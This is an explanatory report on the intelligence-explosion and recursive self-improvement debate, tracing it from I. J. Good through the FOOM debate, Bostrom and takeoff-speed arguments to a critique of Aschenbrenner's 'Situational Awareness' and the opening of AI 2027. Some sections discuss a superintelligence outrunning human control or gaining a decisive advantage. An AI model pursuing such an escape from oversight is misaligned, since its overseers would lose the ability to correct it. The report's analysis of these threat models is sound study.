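# The return of "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" to mainstream discussion of AI

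## What do "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" mean, and where did they come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI systems do so much of the research on AI that years of progress fit into months or less. It would be driven by recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. RSI is called "full" when no human directs the work. Most versions of the idea start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do, and end with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Writers on the subject call the transition between the two "takeoff", and much of their disagreement is about how long it would last.

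The British statistician I. J. Good gave the intelligence explosion argument its classic form in 1965. For the next half century, mostly futurists, a few philosophers and the readers of certain online forums discussed it. In 2024 and 2025 it reached a far wider public through the essay series "Situational Awareness", the scenario AI 2027 and statements by the heads of AI companies. Most of the points now in dispute are older than those texts.

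### Good's argument

Good had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. His famous passage is only a few sentences long, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes its core. Set out as steps, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
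3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

An extract on Gizmodo from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013) calls this "a simple and elegant proof". That is about right up to step 3, which follows from the definition and step 2. But in step 4, Good's "unquestionably" assumes that improvements do not get harder faster than the designers get better. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer could plausibly improve on it, but the gains might shrink. Suppose the first successor is 20% more capable, the next 10%, the next 5%, with each gain half the last. Every machine would be better than the one before it, but all of them would be less than 1.5 times as capable as the first ultraintelligent machine. Good's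 passage also gives no timescale. If each machine needed thirty years to design the next, steps 1 to 3 would still hold, but progress would be too slow to call an explosion.

Good assumed the existence of a machine that would start the explosion and did not argue for it, though he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

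Dating the idea to 1965 is partly a convention. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces its earlier steps. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann lectured on automata that build other automata. He said the process can become "explosive" above a critical level of complexity, while below that level each generation is simpler than its parent. In 1951 Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Good wrote of an "explosion" in 1959, starting from a machine just capable enough to design a better one. Current arguments are closer to this version than to his 1965 one, because they usually start with AI that matches human AI researchers, a much weaker starting point than a machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

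### The Singularity and FOOM

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed Good's passage at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He called the event the Singularity, a point beyond which our existing models of the world stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, from computer networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvement of the human brain.

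Two of Vinge's less famous remarks have aged better than the name. He wrote that if people never manage to automate the design work that better hardware requires, hardware progress will level off and the runaway will never start, leaving the world with very powerful machines and no way to improve them further. He also doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. That doubt is relevant to any forecast in which superintelligence comes from running a great many human-level researchers very quickly.

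Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized Vinge's term "singularity". More precise work took place elsewhere, above all in a long 2008 blog debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). FOOM is forum slang for a very fast takeoff, typically of one system in days or weeks.

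Yudkowsky tried to give a reason, which Good had not, to expect this loop to behave differently from earlier progress. He observed that natural selection designs organisms, but organisms almost never change how natural selection works (sexual reproduction is one of the rare exceptions). Similarly, human brains produce science and tools, but nobody has yet redesigned the brain. In both cases the process that makes the improvements stays nearly fixed while its products accumulate. An AI that could understand and rewrite its own source code would have no such fixed part, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself. A weak AI could not use this ability, just as a chimpanzee could not redesign its own brain if given the chance. Past some threshold of ability, though, earlier growth curves would no longer predict how fast the AI would improve.

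One objection to an intelligence explosion is that each equal step of improvement might require exponentially more effort than the last. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection acted on our ancestors at a roughly constant rate and did not need exponentially more time for each step towards humans. He granted that this was reasoning by analogy, which could support qualitative predictions at best. It is not a strong reply, because the difficulty of getting from ape to human may be little guide to the difficulty of improving on human intelligence.

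Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance, and he thought something close to it had already been tried. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a head start on so general a technology, but the team displaced nobody. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders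 and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because a tool like the mouse helps researchers without changing their brains. Hanson pointed out in reply that being able to rewrite oneself is different from knowing how to do it usefully. He also argued that if changes to the improver itself had caused the great accelerations in history, one would expect writing and science to have brought about farming and industry. He thought the evidence was against this, since few people in early farming societies could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming.

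Hanson extrapolated from past growth that the world economy would double about once a month after the next great transition. But he denied that one project, working in private, would race ahead of everyone else. So the two men disagreed less about whether AI would change the world quickly than about where the change would happen, in one laboratory or across an economy of firms that trade with and copy one another.

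Both returned to the subject in 2013. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast the question as an open problem about returns: how much more intelligence does a system gain when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself? Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, argued that the study of economic growth was the right place to look for an answer, since no other field deals with growth in such broad capabilities. The two thus agreed on a good deal. Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had scaled and generalised sooner than the view he had defended against Hanson suggested, so machines became widely capable before any had completely rewritten itself.

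### Chalmers, Bostrom and slow takeoff

The philosopher David Chalmers brought the argument into academic philosophy in 2010. His version has three stages: AI at the human level, AI beyond it, and AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. To explain the move from each stage to the next, he examined a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good had assumed this without stating it, and Chalmers made it explicit, so critics could challenge it. Chalmers also allowed that "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision by people or machines not to go on, could stop the process even if every premise about intelligence were true.

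Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the idea famous with *Superintelligence* in 2014. He defined takeoff as the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would last minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or more. Bostrom's main concern was control. In a fast takeoff, the first project to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world before anyone could correct its mistakes.

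*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) made the best-known case against the fast version. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the technology itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one. That system would bring growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The last step to AGI would then happen in a world that earlier AI had already transformed, with no single group far ahead.

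Christiano proposed a test for the claim, which he and Yudkowsky discussed in a written exchange in 2021. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because an economy must grow at about 19% a year to double in four years, whereas one growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years. Under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", Christiano argued that if weaker systems matter more, the upheaval begins sooner.

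People who expect a sudden jump in AI capability often point out that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having brains of similar design. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology, so a small shift in what it selected for could produce a large gain. AI developers try to make systems useful at every stage, so they should leave fewer such gains available. A later essay, *Foom and Doom 1*, argues that smooth progress would require a bottleneck that lets AI become impressive but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of further work, and it finds no apparent candidate. The disagreement probably depends mainly on whether anyone can name a lasting bottleneck, which would be a reason to expect a gradual takeoff. The usual candidate is computing power.

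By 2023 there was considerable middle ground between the two positions. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled takeoff from the growth of computing power. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still dangerous.

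### Four developments that people run together

Many arguments about the intelligence explosion go wrong because one side is talking about AI that helps researchers and the other about superintelligence. These arguments involve at least four different developments, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest form is AI assistance, in which programs write code, run experiments or suggest ideas, and people decide what to do with the results. In a loose sense, this has happened for as long as computers have helped design computers. AI assistance can become extensive without becoming full automation, in which AI systems do all the work of AI research, including choosing what to work on. The tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, but people still had to do the remaining 10% in sequence at human speed, research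 would go only ten times faster.

Full automation also doesn't guarantee an accelerating feedback loop. Replacing every human researcher with a faster machine might give one large jump in speed, after which progress continues at the new rate or slows down as the easy discoveries run out. For the loop to accelerate, each round of improvement has to make the next round quicker, despite any increase in the difficulty of the problems and any limit on computing power for experiments. A formula gives the threshold for acceleration, but economists and AI researchers disagree about whether AI research meets it.

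Even if the self-improvement loop accelerates, it may not lead to superintelligence. Progress might hit a limit, perhaps in the algorithms or the supply of chips, when AI systems are cheap and fast but no smarter than a good human scientist. The loop might also improve only the skills that are easy to measure. An AI could become extraordinarily good at making training runs efficient but remain mediocre at judging what a foreign government will do.

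The four also need not arrive in order. Acceleration could begin while people still do part of the work, and human researchers could in principle reach superintelligence slowly, without any runaway acceleration. The term "recursive self-improvement" also has more than one meaning. In Yudkowsky's posts it meant an AI rewriting its own code, including its most basic parts, but many people now use it whenever one generation of AI helps to build the next. This report uses the broad sense and adds "full" when no human directs the work.

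### Was the idea fringe before 2024?

The idea was fringe in the sense that few AI researchers worked on it or defended it in public. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, described even general AI as only a distant guiding idea for most of the field, which a small minority pursued directly. The FOOM debate had an audience of thousands of blog readers, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. When Bostrom's book drew wider notice, the response within the field was often scornful. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), many prominent researchers thought his basic views were implausible, or a distraction from nearer benefits and dilemmas. In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

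The idea was not obscure, however. The New Yorker had published a long profile, and Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* retold Good's argument respectfully. More importantly, someone had asked the researchers about it.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Some were asked how likely it was that a short version of the intelligence explosion argument was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that in less than five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Twelve per cent answered "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21%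 "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely".

The team repeated the question in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted. Each question about an intelligence explosion went to only about 300 of them. These are the median answers, with the number of people who answered in brackets. "Human level" here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

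| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the intelligence explosion argument broadly correct? | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Explosive technological progress two years after human level | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after human level | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans two years after human level | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
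| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after human level | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

The top row makes support for the argument look slightly stronger than it was. In 2016 exactly half the respondents chose one of the two "unlikely" answers, so the median only just landed in the middle band. The question was also easy to agree with, since it asked only whether a loop *could* speed things up tenfold once AI already did nearly all the research. When respondents were asked whether AI would be vastly better than humans two years after reaching human level, the median fell to 10%. They seem to have distinguished the feedback loop from the superintelligence it might quickly produce, which popular accounts often fail to do.

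They also thought the starting condition was far off. In 2016, the median estimates for when machines could take over the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years away, depending on where respondents had studied. A researcher could therefore give even odds to an argument about what would happen after that and still see no reason to discuss it at work.

These surveys are weak evidence, because each had only 200 to 400 respondents, most of the people asked did not reply, and small changes in wording could shift answers on other questions by decades. Still, all three gave the same result. Grace and colleagues described it in 2017 as "possible but improbable", and wrote in the later paper that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence. Dismissals like Etzioni's therefore did not represent the field well, since about half of those who answered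 in 2016 gave the argument at least an even chance of being right.

The expected date changed first. ChatGPT was released in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. None of the medians in the table changed over that period.

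## How does "Situational Awareness" argue for an intelligence explosion?

"Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" is a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him that April from a team that studied how people could control AI far smarter than themselves. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company considered a leak of sensitive information. He was in his early twenties and had done research in economics. Alongside the series, he launched a fund to invest in AGI, so he stood to gain if other investors adopted his view, but readers can check most of his arithmetic.

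I. J. Good's argument gave no timescale for an intelligence explosion and no reason to expect the machine that would start it. Aschenbrenner tried to supply both from published trends. He made two independent claims. The first was that steady growth in the resources behind AI would probably produce AGI by about 2027. The second was that AGI would then automate AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year or less.

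### Counting the OOMs

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) counts orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. An OOM is a factor of ten, so half an OOM is a factor of about three. An algorithm that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power adds one OOM, just as ten times as many chips would.

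The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies kept spending more. The best data on algorithmic efficiency came from image recognition, where it also improved by about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021. The research group Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. AI companies had by then stopped publishing their best methods, so Aschenbrenner also looked at prices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cost 57 to 85 times less to use than the original GPT-4 and performed nearly as well. But these prices reflect the cost of running a model, which can fall without training becoming cheaper.

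He then compared the growth between two OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-4, with the growth he expected by the end of 2027. These are his estimates in OOMs:

| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

Four years at the trend rates would give 4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000. His best guess of 5 OOMs is ten times larger, partly because nearly five years separate GPT-4's release in March 2023 from the end of 2027. He also thought it plausible that a company would build a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which would raise the contribution of computing power from 2 OOMs to 3. At these rates one OOM takes a year, so if the lower figure is right, the forecast slips by only about a year.

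The sum leaves out what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", the gains from removing limits on a trained model. A person who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and until recently language models had to work that way. He estimates that letting them write out their steps helped as much on such problems as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. GPT-4 completed 5% of METR's tasks as a raw model, 20% in the form OpenAI released, and nearly 40% with further training and better tools.

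Aschenbrenner expected much larger gains from letting models think for longer. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. He equated a few hundred tokens with a few minutes of human thought and a few million with months of work. In mid-2024, models could not reason coherently beyond a few hundred tokens. He guessed that a modest amount of extra training might fix this, and three months later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length. He thought a chatbot with memory, tools and the ability to use a computer would become a "drop-in remote worker" that could spend weeks completing a project on its own.

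Aschenbrenner conceded that nobody could measure "unhobbling", which includes turning chatbots into agents, on the same scale as the other gains. This is a problem for a method based on counting orders of magnitude. His forecast of AGI by 2027 depends on agents as well as on five orders of magnitude more effective compute, because even a much better chatbot would not automate research.

He also saw a shortage of training text as a serious threat to the trend. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, holds only about 30 trillion without duplicates. He guessed that companies would get round this by having models practise and learn from their own attempts, as the program AlphaGo did with the board game Go. But he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

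He also wrote that if this decade's growth does not produce AGI, AGI might be a long way off. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending hundreds of billions only once, and the switch to chips specialised for AI is also a one-time gain. He therefore expected growth of more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s and much slower growth after the early 2030s.

### From OOMs to school ages

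To estimate how clever an AI with five more OOMs would be, Aschenbrenner compared models with children. He rated GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler. He argued that if about five OOMs took AI from preschooler to high-schooler, another five should take it from there to outperforming people with PhDs.

There is good evidence that models improve predictably with effective compute, both at predicting text and on many tests, but no test measures them in school years. Aschenbrenner based the ages on exam results and on what had impressed people about each model when it came out, and he called such comparisons "difficult and flawed". In Lawfare in August 2024, Trent Kannegieter listed the high-schooler rating as the argument's first "leap of faith", since the projection starts from it. GPT-4 could recall more facts than any adult, but unlike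 a high-schooler, it could not carry out a plan over several days or remember last week's conversation. Its equivalent age, and how much it still has to improve, therefore depend on which skill one compares.

Aschenbrenner replied that most such failures were hobbles and that the models already had most of the raw intelligence. He may have been right, but this makes the ratings hard to test, because passing an exam counts as evidence for a model's rating while failing at something a child can do is attributed to a hobble.

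The scale of human development also has no example beyond the expert, where the argument most needs one. He remarked that AI was developing at about three times the pace of a child. Four more years at that pace would turn a 17-year-old into a 29-year-old, a reasonable picture of a newly qualified expert. Another twelve years of development would produce a 41-year-old, who is not a superintelligence. Yet he described the result of the intelligence explosion as another jump of the same size, starting from the expert.

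But his case for the explosion does not need the comparisons to school ages. He defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and people can check directly whether a system meets that definition.

### A hundred million automated researchers

Aschenbrenner quotes Good at the head of his second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, but like most current writers he starts from AI that matches human researchers. This AI would only need to do AI research, which happens on computers and consists of reading papers, having ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. It would not need to control robots or do laboratory biology. He points out that some of the field's biggest advances were very simple, such as adding a layer's input back to its output.

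He then estimated how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run:

1. There would be tens of millions of AI chips, counted in units of Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. (His total requires about 30 million.)
2. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, one dollar buys about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
3. A person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour.
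4. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives about 170 million human equivalents, which he rounded to 200 million. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million.

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that every input is rough. The estimate assumes that the best models will cost no more per token as they improve, and it leaves no chips for paying customers. If human thought were worth 1,000 tokens a minute, the total would fall to 10 million. These problems do little to weaken the argument, because a leading AI company in 2024 had only a few hundred researchers. A more important limitation is that the estimate counts tokens and assumes they are good enough for research. GPT-4 running on all those chips would have produced a trillion tokens an hour, but it could not have done a researcher's job.

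The copies could also run faster than people. Citing an estimate by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, Aschenbrenner wrote that one copy running k² times as fast could replace k³ copies of a model. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, and total output falls to a fifth. He thought this tradeoff could produce about a million researchers working at 100 times human speed, and that better algorithms would probably then let all 100 million copies run that fast.

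He expected this roughly millionfold increase in effort to make algorithmic progress only ten times faster. Automated researchers would gain 5 OOMs in a year, without any additional chips, while human researchers would need a decade at 0.5 OOMs a year. Later writers call this a software intelligence explosion. The tenfold speedup applies only to algorithms, so if computing power kept growing at its usual 0.5 OOMs a year, effective compute would grow by 5.5 OOMs a year instead of 1.

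A tenfold gain from a millionfold increase in research effort seems cautious if the speed of research rises as a fixed power of effort. That power need only be one sixth, so doubling the number of researchers would speed up research by just 12%. But this assumes that additional researchers always help at least a little. If they are all waiting for the same experiments to finish, a hundred million may be hardly faster than a thousand.

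### Limited compute

Aschenbrenner discussed five possible bottlenecks and considered the limited supply of chips for experiments the most important. Automated researchers would have no more chips than human researchers have. He accepted that this ruled out a millionfold speed-up and an overnight explosion, but he found it hard to believe that automated researchers could not use the same chips ten times as effectively.

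He pointed out that much research needs few chips. The first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on eight chips for a few days. With five more orders of magnitude of effective compute, a company could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year, and each gain in efficiency would allow more. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that automated researchers should cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of 3 to 10, by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. Automated researchers might also develop better judgement about which experiments to run. An intern had told him that a senior researcher kept turning down proposed experiments because their results were already predictable. AI systems could learn to predict results too, by training on those of millions of experiments.

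Making fewer mistakes could provide almost all of the tenfold gain by itself, though the evidence for this is a few conversations. The point about small experiments is weaker, because the definition of a small experiment changes as models grow. An idea that works at GPT-4's size may fail in a model with 100,000 times the effective compute, which is partly why companies spend heavily on large tests. Aschenbrenner answered that researchers in a hurry could skip many of those tests and pursue only the biggest gains.

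Aschenbrenner credited the best objection he had heard to his friend James Bradbury, who asked why academics contribute so little to leading models if more researchers would speed up progress so much. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside companies produce most of the progress in those models. Bradbury's explanation was that the academics lack computing power.

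Aschenbrenner replied that only a few thousand of the academics were comparable in quality to company researchers, and that until recently most of them had not worked on language models. They also lacked the companies' unpublished knowledge, so they often solved the wrong problems or compared their ideas with badly tuned models. And they could not copy themselves or work at 100 times human speed. He added that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI, yet did not seem to be far ahead in algorithms.

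These replies weaken Bradbury's evidence but give little support to the opposite view. Academics differ from company researchers in computing power, knowledge and choice of topic, so their record cannot show which of these holds them back. The rumour about Google has the same problem. A better test would be a company whose research labour grew enormously while its supply of chips did not, but no such company existed in 2024.

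Even if the experiments went perfectly, training the improved model would still take months. Aschenbrenner suggested training a new model only once or twice during the explosion, or giving up one of the five orders of magnitude to finish a training run in days. He found the first option "kind of scary" because each model would be a large jump beyond the last, with no intermediate models for people to learn from.

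### The last tenth of the job

Partial automation leaves people as the bottleneck. Economists often use this point to explain why automation has not caused explosive growth, and Aschenbrenner agreed with them about the economy as a whole. But he argued that an intelligence explosion requires full automation of only one small occupation, AI research, and could happen while other jobs, such as hairdressing, were still done by people.

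He did expect the last tenth of a researcher's job to be unusually hard to automate. AI might write better code than the best engineers and still have blind spots elsewhere. But this unevenness would also mean that, by the time AI matched people at its worst skill, it would be far better than them at the others. He thought the delay would last a couple of years and offered a softened timetable:

| Period | What AI can do | Speed-up |
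|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Most of an engineer's work, with blind spots | 1.5–2 times |
| 2027/28 | More than 90% of a researcher's work | Over 3 times |
| 2028/29 | All of it, leading to superintelligence | Over 10 times |

The middle row's estimate is fairly cautious, because automating 90% of the work could in principle speed up research tenfold. The dates are weaker, because Aschenbrenner had no data on how long the final tenth would take to automate and based "a couple of years" on the general pace of AI progress.

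Aschenbrenner has kept roughly to this schedule. In November 2026 he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence' in 2028*. In the same letter, he estimated that AI progress was already running at 1.5 to 2 times its former speed, and that 2027 would bring two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate, with a median of three, according to a Tencent article, 晓静 (2026), *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*.

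### Physical limits

Algorithms cannot improve forever. Aschenbrenner noted that another 25 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains would mean training a model like GPT-4 with fewer than ten arithmetic operations, which is absurd. But he thought five were well within reach because current methods were so crude. Llama 3 used as much computing power to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. People also learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need, so learning methods much better than current ones must be possible.

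Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) is still a large gain. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips and assumed that training took three months, which comes to 54 million chip-hours. He forecast that algorithms would become 2 OOMs more efficient by 2027 and another 5 during the intelligence explosion. After those seven OOMs, the same training would take one A100 about five hours. Nothing known rules that out, but the human brain is weak evidence that engineers could get there in a year. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how to build it, and its design evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

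### Ideas that get harder to find, and a loop that fizzles

Each further gain takes more work as researchers use up the easy ideas, so one objection is that 100 million automated researchers might be only just enough to keep progress at its current rate. Aschenbrenner called this a "knife-edge" assumption. He guessed that a company might need a few thousand researchers after four more years to maintain the trend, so it would be a strange coincidence if the number required were 100 million.

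A better objection is that progress would jump at first and then fizzle out. That depends on how much harder each tenfold gain in efficiency makes the next one. If the next is less than ten times as hard, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and the loop speeds up. Aschenbrenner made a rough estimate from recent history. At 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms became 100 times more efficient in four years, while the number of people doing relevant research at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, from tens to hundreds. Because the 100-fold gain had taken far less than 100 times more effort, he concluded that the loop would probably sustain itself.

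In the notation of growth models, gaining two OOMs of efficiency from one OOM of effort means returns to research (r) of about 2, and the loop needs r to be above 1. But he counted only people as effort. The computing power used for training also grew by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or 100-fold in four years, and computing power for experiments may well have kept pace. If the additional chips produced most of the discoveries, then 100 times more progress took 100 times more input, and r is only about 1. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips would stay fixed, so progress could not come from adding more. The compute bottleneck could therefore also undermine this reply, which makes the two objections harder to answer together than separately.

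Aschenbrenner's fallback argument does not require r to be above 1. Even if the loop died out, the initial increase in research effort would be enormous. Suppose each doubling of total effort produced only half a doubling in efficiency. A millionfold increase in effort would still give a thousandfold gain, or three OOMs, which is less than he predicted but equal to six years of ordinary algorithmic progress. This is probably his strongest reply, because it needs only a very large workforce and some way to make it useful. AGI and a great many chips would supply the workforce, but its usefulness again depends on how far thinking can replace experiments.

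Aschenbrenner expects AI to go from fully automated researchers to vast superintelligence in about a year, though he says it might take a few years or only a few months. He gives no probabilities, and his stated confidence varies. Near the start of the first chapter, he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Near its end, he writes that "we are on course" for it, then shortly afterwards warns that "the error bars are large". In the final chapter, he describes the series as the single most likely scenario but says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong.

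### The Project

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to solve robotics, compress a century of research into years and make existing armies obsolete. In *IV. The Project*, he therefore predicted that the United States government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that it would not leave superintelligence to a start-up, which he compared to leaving the atomic bomb to Uber.

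He did not think this required formal nationalisation. It might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with AI companies agreeing "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge their efforts. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He said his main claim was a prediction, but he also defended the project as the only sane choice. He argued that private companies could not keep China from stealing their models and that no chief executive should command something so powerful.

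He also thought a lead over China mattered for safety. He regarded controlling superintelligence as an unsolved but solvable problem that a rapid intelligence explosion would make much harder. A country with a two-year lead could pause to deal with a dangerous system, but one with a two-month lead probably would not dare. Once American victory was certain, the United States could offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects.

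The case for an emergency project depends heavily on speed, and much of it would no longer hold if the explosion took ten years or stalled. Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly, but he rejected it because he expected a year in which the situation changed every week. In Lawfare, Kannegieter worried mainly that belief in a very short deadline can justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories, shutting out foreign researchers and banning some large models. He argued that such measures could stifle the collaboration needed to solve the hard problems.

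### How people received it

The series spread quickly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had known Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Aschenbrenner said that the survival of liberal democracy was at stake. Ivanka Trump recommended the series on X in September 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of a national superintelligence project, links to the series in its notes. In *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026), Son wrote for CNBC that the series had become "required reading in Silicon Valley".

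People who worked on AI safety had more mixed feelings. Many already took a fast takeoff seriously and were glad to see someone set out the numbers. But Aschenbrenner had dismissed the "doomers" among them as out of touch with how deep learning works, and had rejected their calls for a pause. Some critics replied that telling the US government it was in a race with China could help start one, and that such an American view of the problem would alienate researchers elsewhere. Others complained that his best-known graph treats OOMs, calendar years and a child's growth as one scale, and that converting human thought into tokens gives a false impression of precision.

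Aschenbrenner's record since then has impressed investors, but it is weak evidence for an intelligence explosion. His fund rose more than tenfold before bets on AI shares made with borrowed money nearly destroyed it in July 2026. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes a New Yorker article by Stephen Witt that credits Aschenbrenner with correctly predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget, Chinese spies would target AI companies, traditional software firms would struggle, and AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. These predictions support his extrapolation of spending and capability, but they would have come true in much the same way even if a shortage of chips had left automated researchers idle most of the time.

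## How does AI 2027 describe an intelligence explosion, and how sound is its model?

Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into about a year, but he wrote little about how that year would go. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes the process month by month and estimates how fast research moves at each stage. The group's founder, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

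A forecast spreads probability over many outcomes, while a scenario follows one of them in detail. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten independent turns and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for that level of detail. He thought specific hypotheses were worth working through even when each one was unlikely.

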